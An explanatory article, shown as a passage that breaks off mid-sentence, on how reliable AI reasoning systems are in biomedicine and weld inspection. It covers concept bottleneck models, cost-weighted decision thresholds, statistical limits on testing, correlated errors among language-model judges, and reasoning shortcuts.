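# The reliability of machine reasoning in biomedicine and advanced manufacturing

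## Machine reasoning, concept-based systems and the cost of error

In machine reasoning, a computer system reaches a conclusion through intermediate steps, which may be written sentences, named concepts such as "irregular shape", or logical rules. In medicine, these systems summarise patient records, read scans and suggest diagnoses. In factories, they inspect welds, monitor tool wear and help to plan production. Such a system is reliable if its conclusions are right often enough, and its mistakes are mild enough, for how people use it. This is hard to establish because the right answer is often unknown when the decision must be made. For example, a biopsy result comes days after the scan, and a weld may fail years after its inspection.

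A diagnosis can also be wrong when every step in the reasoning is carried out correctly. In *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) sort medical tasks using three types of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction draws a general rule from many cases, and abduction infers the most likely cause of an observation. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe diagnosis as a cycle of all three, in which abduction supplies candidate diseases, deduction works out which findings or tests would distinguish them, and induction weighs the results. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion, and only if the rule it applies is true. For example, applying the rule "high fever indicates infection" to a patient with a high fever leads to a diagnosis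 of infection, which may be wrong because heatstroke also causes fever.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on text. It answers questions and can write out steps before its answer. Users first obtained these steps by asking for them, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers of medical models now also train them on worked examples and then reward them for correct conclusions, as Ren and colleagues describe. A doctor can check the written steps, but the model's design does not guarantee that the final answer follows from them.

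An agent is a language model that calls tools (databases, simulators, machines) in a loop and decides what to do next. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe this loop for ultrasonic metal welding, which joins battery parts by vibration, in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and either requests a tool call or gives its answer. The surrounding software runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.

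A technician might ask which of eight welding cycles shows the most tool wear. A separate classifier estimates the wear for each cycle, so the agent only has to fetch all eight values, keep each one with its cycle and pick the largest. Even when every tool works correctly, the agent can get this wrong by skipping a cycle or attaching a value to the wrong one, and the answer will still look plausible. A silent failure is a wrong result that the system reports as finished and correct.

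By late 2026, lack of knowledge is a weak explanation for such errors. Ren and colleagues report that language models reach passing or near-expert scores on standard medical examinations. In the welding tests Ajenifujah and colleagues ran in July 2026, three Anthropic models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) were right in all 18 of their attempts at questions about batches of cycles, and stronger models have appeared since. Yet even advanced models did much worse on a test Ren's group built from real hospital data than on examinations, so applying medical knowledge to a particular patient is evidently a different ability from having that knowledge.

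### The concept bottleneck

A concept-based system first detects human-named features of its input and then derives its conclusion from them. The standard design is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its name and present form, reviving an idea that other researchers had tried on faces and animals in 2009. It has two parts:

- a function g, which turns the input x (the pixels of a scan, say) into a list of concept values;
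- a function f, which turns that list into the predicted outcome.

The prediction is f(g(x)). The input can affect the outcome only by way of the concept values, hence "bottleneck".

This lets a person intervene by correcting a detected concept, after which the system recomputes its conclusion. In Koh's example, a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur on a knee x-ray is an artefact, changes that one value and obtains a new arthritis grade. The correction changes only the model's description of the knee, so the new grade does not predict what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur.

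Predicting through named concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee x-rays, where the best bottleneck models of 2020 had a root-mean-square error of 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model named the wrong species 20% of the time, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. That bird model had learned g and f jointly, which lets training adjust the concept values to improve the prediction of the outcome. This makes leakage more likely. Leakage is information about the outcome that a concept's value carries beyond what the concept's name describes.

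Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, with concepts taken from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary radiologists use to describe breast lesions. Once the system has located a lesion, g estimates five features: its shape, its orientation, its margin, its echo pattern (how the inside reflects sound) and its posterior features (how the tissue behind it looks). An oval lesion with a sharp margin, lying parallel to the skin, suggests a benign growth, while an irregular one with a blurred margin suggests cancer. The function f then combines the five estimates into a probability of cancer.

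In the simplest version, f is little more than a weighted sum, so a doctor can see how much each feature contributed. That version had an AUROC of 0.863, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing scores 0.5. The system detected suspicious margins with an AUROC of 0.92 but suspicious posterior features with only 0.62, and the two radiologists who read a shared set of images also agreed poorly on posterior features. A doctor can overrule any of the five values, though some corrections made the final conclusion worse.

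Other designs let some image information bypass the concept bottleneck. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used images from 9,941 patients and combined BI-RADS descriptors with features of the image itself before the diagnosis. Correcting a descriptor therefore may not change the diagnosis.

Weld inspection fits the same two-function plan. The function g could read a radiograph and report whether it shows a crack, whether the metal has fused completely and how large any pores are, and f could apply an acceptance rule to that report. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* that the rules for pressure vessels never permit cracks or lack of fusion but may permit pores of limited size. A weld with one small pore can therefore pass while one with a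 hairline crack fails, and the inspector can see which concept decided the result. According to *Towards a Deep Learning-based Online Quality Prediction System for Welding Processes* (2023), the result is usually just OK or not OK.

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) describes an inspection system in which image detectors check a component for defects and ten rules determine whether it is rejected. The rules come from existing quality standards, with the limits converted from millimetres to pixels.

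Researchers call a system neuro-symbolic when f is a fixed logical rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) explains that developers usually train such systems with labels for the final outputs but not for the concepts. The system can therefore learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still produces the right outputs on the training data.

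"Concept-based" also describes programs that reason over medical ontologies, which are structured catalogues of diseases, symptoms and the relations between them. The term also covers language models that predict the next sentence as a point in a space of sentence meanings, rather than word by word.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation, and NASA gives the usual definitions. Verification means checking that a system or an answer meets a stated specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system serve their purpose in the real setting. A weld-inspection program passes verification if it rejects every test weld whose pores exceed the stated limit. It may still fail validation because the limit is wrong for the vessel or because the plant's radiographs look different from the test images.

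The second of those problems is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it is used on. Ordinary changes can cause one. For example, programs that predict weld quality from sensor readings fail when a plant switches from overlapping joints to T-joints, according to *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025).

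Assurance is the wider task of giving the people responsible for a system good reasons to be confident in it. They can set out those reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

### Why average accuracy misleads

In a group of 1,000 women, five of whom have breast cancer, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99.5% accurate. A second program that finds all five cancers but sends 100 healthy women for a further scan is 90% accurate. Almost anyone would prefer the second program, but it scores lower because a missed cancer and an unneeded scan each count as one mistake. The missed cancers are also errors of omission, meaning harm from something left undone or unasked, such as a test not ordered.

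The remedy is to put the costs into the decision. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Ordering a scan is wasteful if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Ordering nothing is harmful if she is ill, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). The scan is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss),

and solving for p gives the action threshold:

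p = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as an unneeded scan, the threshold probability of disease for ordering the scan is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A doctor who accepts that ratio should order the scan even for a patient who is 99.8% likely to be healthy. With equal costs the threshold is 50%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) observed that ordinary training implies this threshold because standard learning methods aim for maximum accuracy. Elkan also warned that both costs have to be measured from the same baseline, so each should be the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one.

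Statistics alone cannot supply a ratio like 1,000 to 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Guidance often sets the threshold for advanced surgery at 10%, which amounts to accepting nine unneeded advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. In a discussion among clinicians from several countries, thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, so they disagreed widely about the relative harms. Under BI-RADS, which breast radiologists use, a lesion with a cancer risk of up to 2% calls for a follow-up in six months, according to *Post-Hoc Explainability of BI-RADS Descriptors in a Multi-task Framework* (2023). Anyone who moves to biopsy just above 2% is treating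 a delayed cancer diagnosis as about 49 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

Van Calster's group recommend reporting a measure that accounts for the consequences of errors, such as net benefit. It counts the patients whom a system correctly flags and subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by the odds at the threshold. At 1,000 to 1, each false alarm subtracts a thousandth of a found cancer from the score. The program that finds all five cancers scores 4.9 per 1,000 women, and the one that declares everybody healthy scores zero.

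In a factory, a false alarm sends a good part to scrap or needless repair, and a miss is an escaped defect, a faulty part that passes inspection. Di Francesco and colleagues examined an image classifier for weld radiographs that labelled 231 of 246 test images correctly, or 94%. Its 15 errors included five false alarms and two missed cracks, out of 64 cracked welds. They assumed that repairing a crack costs £1,000, repairing porosity costs £500, and leaving a crack in service costs about £49,000 on average. At those prices, the five false alarms cost £3,000 in total and the two missed cracks about £97,500. Repairing a suspected crack is therefore cheaper on average than leaving it when the probability that it is a crack exceeds roughly 2%.

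At the same prices, a single accuracy figure is not enough to decide whether to automate, because the cheaper option depends on the condition of the weld. The classifier cost £93 per radiograph for sound welds, against £350 for a human inspector, but £3,156 for cracked welds, against £1,350. The human figures generously assume that the inspector never errs. A mixed scheme, in which the inspector looks only at radiographs that the classifier marks as showing a crack or a lack of penetration, was cheapest for sound welds. If cracks were the only defect, this scheme would pay off overall only where more than 87% of the welds were sound.

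All of this assumes that the system is well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the disease. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order in which a system ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues suggest the example of dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100. The AUROC stays the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer falls below the threshold for advanced surgery. Checking calibration at very low thresholds also requires many patients. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.1%, one has the disease on average, and in more than a third of such groups nobody does.

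## Why conclusions at the edge of knowledge are hard to check: the mathematical limits

Measuring a system's net benefit or calibration requires eventually learning the truth about each patient or weld. For a conclusion at the edge of knowledge, such as a proposed drug target, nobody knows the truth yet. Four mathematical limits restrict how well anyone can check such a conclusion, however capable the AI model that produced it.

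### No answer key

Some claims are easy to check even when they were hard to find. A computer program can check a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can run new code against a set of tests. But in much of empirical science, as *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) puts it, "the verifier is not the analysis but nature". To check the claim that blocking a certain protein will slow a disease, someone has to block the protein and see what happens.

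Experiments use up samples and instrument time, and *Scaling Science* (2026) notes that they also have to wait for reactions and cell cultures. Faster computers do little to reduce these demands. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the cost of producing a hypothesis will approach zero, while the cost of physically testing one will barely change without heavy investment in laboratories.

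Making hypotheses cheaper to produce saves little if testing them remains expensive, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a hypothesis costs £100 to produce and £10,000 to test, and one in 20 is true. A laboratory then spends an average of 20 × £10,100 = £202,000 for each true hypothesis it finds. If hypotheses were free, it would still spend £200,000. If they still cost £100 but one in ten were true, it would spend £101,000. A cheap filter that removes false hypotheses before the experiment would therefore save more than cheaper hypotheses would.

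The obvious candidate for the filter is another AI model. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the researchers' own papers, mostly in biology and medicine. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, all superseded by late 2026, to score hypotheses on the same scales. The correlation between the models' scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The scientists marked weak ideas down harshly, while the models rated almost everything as acceptable. The scientists may have been wrong about some of these ideas, since expert opinion is not an experiment, but a filter that passes nearly everything saves few experiments in any case.

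### Base rates

A check can be right 90% of the time even though most of the claims it passes are false. If 5% of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a check that passes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones will pass 45 true hypotheses and 95 false ones.

| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| After a second, independent check | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
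| After a second check that makes the same mistakes | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Two thirds of the hypotheses that pass the first check are false, because false hypotheses outnumbered true ones by 19 to 1 at the start. The second independent check removes most of the remaining false ones but also rejects a few more true ones.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, set out the same reasoning in odds:

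odds after the check = odds before × (chance that a true claim passes / chance that a false claim passes).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much evidence a pass provides. Here it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19 after passing one check and 81 to 19 after passing two. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that the denominator matters most, since a decent check already passes nearly all true hypotheses. Passing every true hypothesis would raise the share of survivors that are true after one check only from 32% to 34%, while cutting the pass rate for false ones from 10% to 1% would raise it to 83%.

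This is a particular problem for generated text. Developers train language models to produce output that people find plausible, so a model's false claims often look as convincing as its true ones. If true and false claims pass a check equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing is no evidence that a claim is true. Kamitani and Shirakawa propose running the whole procedure on cases where the effect is known to be absent and counting how many results still look convincing.

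### When one AI model checks another

The 81% figure assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, but they may partly overlap. If the second check still passes 90% of the true survivors but also passes half of the 95 false ones, the share of true hypotheses among those that pass both checks falls to 46%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa give a general reason to expect problems when a model grades its own work or another model grades it from the same write-up. In a protein study, for example, all the evidence about the protein is in the original data. Rereading the write-up can catch an error in the analysis, but it cannot add evidence missing from the data. A checker can add evidence by bringing in something new, such as another experiment or an independent record.

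Language models also share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. When Kim's group used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, weaker models scored too high because the errors they shared with that model were marked correct.

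Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.2. Even an unlimited supply of similar judges would give no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

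Newer models have not solved this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared Jev, a commercial classifier, with three low-cost language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on grading items such as essays and chatbot replies. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong by the human graders' standard, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's answer, against 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The vendors' more expensive models repeated those errors too. Some of these disagreements with the human graders may reflect grading conventions that neither Jev nor the language models were given, rather than faulty judgment.

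The same problem occurs with medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, each question from a medical examination set eight times. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Counting votes cannot expose these errors because all the votes agree. Wang, Wang and Yang had some success when they retrieved documents containing arguments against each unanimous answer and let the model reconsider. Across their tests, wrong answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases and right ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. A changed answer is therefore a useful sign of error, but most wrong answers did not change.

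A rough estimate shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit to a hospital of using several AI judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) considers three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time (p = 0.15). If their errors were independent, their majority verdict would be wrong 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 6.1% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, it would be wrong 11.4% of the time, only about a quarter less often than a single judge. The review assumed the 0.6 correlation based on other tasks because it had no clinical measurement to use.

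### The rule of three

A developer can avoid judging new claims one by one by testing the whole system on cases whose answers are known. The difficulty is then the number of cases. Let p be the chance of a severe error in one case. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is, by convention, the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

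(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, as in the tables for safety engineers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

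A hospital that will accept at most one severe error in 10,000 consultations needs about 30,000 consultations without one to be confident that a system meets that limit. 10,000 consultations without a severe error are weak evidence, because a system that errs at exactly the permitted rate would achieve this 37% of the time. If one severe error occurs, the hospital needs about 47,000 consultations in total.

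Ladkin and Littlewood also list noticing every failure as a condition for using the formula. If the doctors who review the consultations miss half of the severe errors, 30,000 apparently clean cases support only the claim that severe errors occur in at most one in 5,000 consultations.

Engineers measure the reliability of continuously running machinery in failures per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables include a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, one of the levels in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine's rate is no higher than this takes 3 × 10⁷ hours without failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous operation. A thousand identical machines could provide those hours in about three and a half years if their software stayed unchanged.

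Two papers from 1993 made this argument about aircraft and other critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met that requirement, testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failure.

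Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive tests. They saw testing becoming limited instead by how far engineers could trust the simulation and the program that marks the results. Medical AI has the same limit. A company can easily simulate 30,000 consultations, but a doctor who spent ten minutes marking each one would need 5,000 hours. If the company uses a second language model to mark them, the problem of shared mistakes returns.

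### Ways around the test-size limit

One suggestion is redundancy. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But separately written programs do not fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to programmers making similar mistakes and partly to some inputs being hard for everyone.

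An ordinary test also cannot show that the versions are independent. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is less than 1/300 of the true rate.

A company's record with similar systems is also evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much it should count. If n earlier systems all met their targets, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next system misses its target. The formula assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if the developer has just replaced the underlying language model. A strong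 prior belief can support a bolder claim, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that belief. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical life of a million hours must have more or less believed in the million before testing.

Simplified design is more promising, because it reduces what the tests have to show. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into small, separate subsystems. If an AI controller for a welding robot issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and a simple interlock fails to stop one such command in 10,000, the combined rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. By the rule of three, testing the controller requires about 3,000 hours, or four months, without a dangerous command. Testing the interlock requires 30,000 successful stops, which a test rig can produce quickly. Engineers can analyse the code of a small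 conventional program as well as run it, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines the two methods to bound failure rates with stated confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the interlock does not tend to fail on the same commands that the controller gets wrong. The interlock also helps only with dangerous actions. It can block an excessive drug dose, but it cannot correct an omission, such as a blood test that nobody thought to order.

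Stress testing works well for bridges because stress on steel increases smoothly, so a bridge that carries twice its expected load will also carry the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity, since it fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look ordinary. They consider stress tests good for finding faults but not for measuring how often the system will fail.

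Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a partial answer for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimated the probability that it would produce a specified bad behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method uses information from near misses, which the rule of three leaves out. Testers still have to know which behaviour to look for, and their queries have to resemble those users will send.

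### When test cases differ from use

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble those met in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a sample of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a sample of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both calculations are correct, but neither sample matches the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, which would give an accuracy of 90.7%.

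For the same reason, two systems with equal test scores can perform differently in use. Suppose two weld-inspection programs are tested on 900 overlapping joints and 100 T-joints. Program A is right on 95% of the overlapping joints and 85% of the T-joints, and program B is right on 94% of each, so both score 94% overall. In a plant that makes nine T-joints for every overlapping joint, A's score would fall to 86% and B's would stay at 94%. Reporting a separate score for each type of joint would reveal this difference. It would not reveal a difference that the test doesn't cover, such as one program having learned a reasoning shortcut that happened to work on every test image.

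When only the mix of cases changes, a tester who knows the new mix can reweight the old results, as Wiesbrock does with the cats and dogs. Reweighting fails when the cases themselves change, for example because the plant buys a new x-ray machine. The way people set up a language model can also matter. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares models answering radiology questions from memory, with retrieved documents, and with conflicting evidence. As its title indicates, safety and accuracy did not move together across these conditions, so a good accuracy score in one setup is poor evidence of safety in another.

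Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must follow the same distribution as those in the test, "not merely similar; but identical". In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a hidden maintenance mode, and the software stops doing its job. The supplier's records don't include this combination because ordinary customers never send it, but a new customer's equipment occasionally does. Although the old and new inputs match in every other respect, the long failure-free record can't be used to predict how the software will behave for the new customer.

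A small mismatch between the test cases and the cases in use can greatly raise the possible failure rate. Suppose a system handles n test cases without a failure, but a fraction e of the cases in use are of a kind that the test never included. The test provides no information about those cases, so the system could fail on all of them, and the failure rate in use could be as high as about 3/n + e. With 30,000 test cases and 1% unfamiliar patients, that is 0.01% + 1%, or roughly 100 times the rate the hospital thought it had established. More test cases of the familiar kind reduce only the first term.

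## Errors of concept-based systems in theory and in bench tests

Because a concept-based system reports its concepts as well as its outcome, a tester can compare each one with the image and may find a fault before it has caused a single wrong diagnosis. Five errors can arise between the image and the outcome:

1. a relevant concept is missing;
2. a concept is wrongly detected;
3. a concept's name does not match what it measures;
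4. a concept's value carries extra information (leakage);
5. the rule from concepts to outcome is wrong.

Researchers have studied these errors mostly on image sets of birds, handwritten digits and simple shapes, because these sets come with labels for every concept. The same errors can occur in hospitals and factories, but at rates that may be quite different.

### Missing and misread concepts

The breast-ultrasound system that Bunnell's group built in 2024 has no concept for calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can accompany cancer. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its list of six concepts. Bunnell's system would assign the same probability of cancer to two lesions that match on all five of its features and differ only in their calcifications. A weld-inspection program whose list covers cracks, lack of fusion and pores cannot report undercut,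 a groove melted into the metal beside the weld. Detecting the listed concepts more accurately does not help in either case.

A short list of concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of the concept bottleneck model on three collections of photographs. One collection has 158 classes of object but labels for only 40 parts. The models detected those parts with 98% to 99% accuracy, but a predictor trained on the true part labels named the right object only about 12% of the time, compared with 77% for an ordinary network that could use the whole image.

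One precaution is to add a second way of predicting the outcome. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) describes ConVAD, which does this to detect defects in photographs of industrial products. One branch classifies images using named concepts such as "uneven tone" or "surface discontinuity", and the other flags images that differ from those of normal products. When the training data included real defects, the concept branch alone had an AUROC of 0.97. When the training data included only artificial defects, the AUROC was 0.77 for the concept branch, 0.90 for the second branch and 0.81 for the two together, so adding the concept branch to the second provided an explanation but made detection worse.

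A system may also wrongly detect a concept on the list. On BUS-BRA, a public set of breast-ultrasound images, the detectors that Lai and colleagues trained did worse on all six concepts than always guessing the most common value.

Real defects are scarce in factories, so developers often train detectors on artificial ones. Stropeni's group used an image-editing model to add defects to photographs of good metal nuts. The trained detectors gave real defective nuts much the same concept values as sound ones, and the average concept AUROC was only 0.59. Adding one real example of each type of defect raised that average to 0.70 and the AUROC for spotting a defective nut from 0.66 to 0.84. The concept labels came from a vision-language model (Gemma 3) and were imperfect. In a check of 400 images, 91.3% of the labels agreed with human annotation.

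Comparing the outputs of several separately trained detectors can reveal a doubtful value while the system is in use. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird. Five detectors put the probability that it had grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the system named the wrong species. Across the test set, disagreement among the detectors was associated with errors. Agreement is weaker evidence that a value is correct, as it is among language models.

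### Right outcomes from wrong concepts

Suppose a production line must stop if the tool is worn or the metal sheet is contaminated. A developer builds this rule into the system and trains the detectors only on past decisions to stop. Those decisions don't show which problem occurred, so the system can learn to report a contaminated sheet as a worn tool and vice versa. It still scores 100% because swapping the two problems doesn't change whether the line should stop. But when a contaminated sheet stops the line, the technician replaces a good tool instead of cleaning the sheet.

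This is a reasoning shortcut. A breast-imaging system with the rule "refer if the margin is blurred or the shape is irregular" could swap the two concepts in the same way, so that it referred the right patients but described their lesions wrongly.

The swap is one of many possible shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* gives a way to count them by taking every possible assignment of reported concepts to true ones, keeping those that produce the right outcome on all the training cases, and subtracting the correct one. The production line has four possible true states: no fault, worn tool only, contaminated sheet only, or both. The line keeps running only when there is no fault, so the system has to report that state correctly. It can report each of the other three states as any of those three and still make the right decision. That gives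 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, of which 26 are wrong.

Separate detectors can remove all 26. If one camera sees only the tool and another sees only the sheet, each detector has to be right whenever its concept alone decides the outcome. This works if the training data include normal running, a worn tool with a clean sheet, and a contaminated sheet with a sound tool. If contamination occurred only alongside worn tools, the sheet detector could report "clean" every time without causing a wrong decision in training. In use, the line would keep running the first time a contaminated sheet was used with a sound tool.

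The paper also proves a general result. Training on outcomes alone recovers the concepts if:

- the input always shows which concepts are present;
- the concepts fully determine the outcome;
- no shortcut that gives each true state one definite report fits the training data;
- the system cannot become more confident of an outcome by hedging between two combinations of concepts that lead to different outcomes;
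- training reaches the best possible fit.

Many tasks fail because some shortcut fits the data, and the problem grows when the system also has to learn the rule. The task of deciding whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum has 64 shortcuts if the developer supplies the rule and about 100,000 if the system learns it. With a learned rule, the theorem guarantees the concepts only up to a change of order or labelling. Someone then has to name the concepts using labelled examples, and a swap does no harm if they name them correctly. On the production line, the names come with the rule, so a swap is an error.

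The paper's experiments, published in February 2025, used handwritten digits and computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Adding two digits allows no shortcut, and most of the models identified the digits well. When the models only had to say whether the sum was odd, they scored 0.90 to 0.99 on that answer (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect), but none scored above 0.49 on the digits. One model scored only 0.43 on the digits even though it had the correct rule built in.

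Three remedies did not improve the detected digits or the learned rule in these tests, even in combination: making the system reconstruct the image from its concepts, spreading its predictions evenly over the concepts, and training it to give similar values to altered copies of an image. The use of altered copies did stop the system from merging different digits into one. Labelling the concepts helped with this task, but training the rule directly on correct examples did not.

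A few labelled examples may be enough to teach a detector the intended concepts. If all that is known about two handwritten digits is that they add up to 10, nine pairs are possible. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the images with one labelled example of each digit, gives more weight to the pairs that resemble those examples, and trains the detector towards those pairs. It identified 96% of digits correctly on one task, against 27% for a method without labelled examples. On small sudoku boards the figures were 99% and 32%. An earlier method that also used one labelled example per concept recovered the concepts about as well, so most of the improvement probably comes from the examples. One confirmed photograph each of a worn tool and a contaminated sheet might therefore prevent a detector from swapping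 those two concepts, although worn tools probably vary more in appearance than handwritten digits do.

Even a full set of concept labels does not ensure that a detector responds to the right part of the image. A detector for "blurred margin" could instead respond to the image texture of one hospital's scanner if that hospital treats most of the cancers. A detector for "scratch" could respond to the lighting at the station where most of the scratched parts were photographed.

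Alshami and colleagues found signs of this in their November 2026 tests. On photographs of birds, five of their six models detected concepts with at least 95% accuracy. The researchers then traced which pixels had influenced each detection, and on average only 28% to 40% of the influence came from the right part of the bird. For small parts of everyday objects the share was about 6% to 7%. These figures depend on the tracing method, and another method gave 65% to 68% for the same bird models.

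A further test avoided tracing by using artificial images of birds with one attribute replaced. The six models each detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. Alshami's group suggest that the models had memorised the usual set of attributes for each species.

### Leakage, and the case for it

Leakage can occur even when a concept's value is correct. Suppose a detector reports 0.8 for "irregular shape" on some lesions and 0.9 on others. A radiologist would read both as irregular. But if training adjusted these values to improve the diagnosis, 0.9 may mean "irregular, with calcifications". In a factory, the value for "pore size" might also indicate that a weld came from an unreliable machine. The system would then keep rating that machine's welds lower even after the machine was repaired.

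Alshami and colleagues measure the leakage of each concept as

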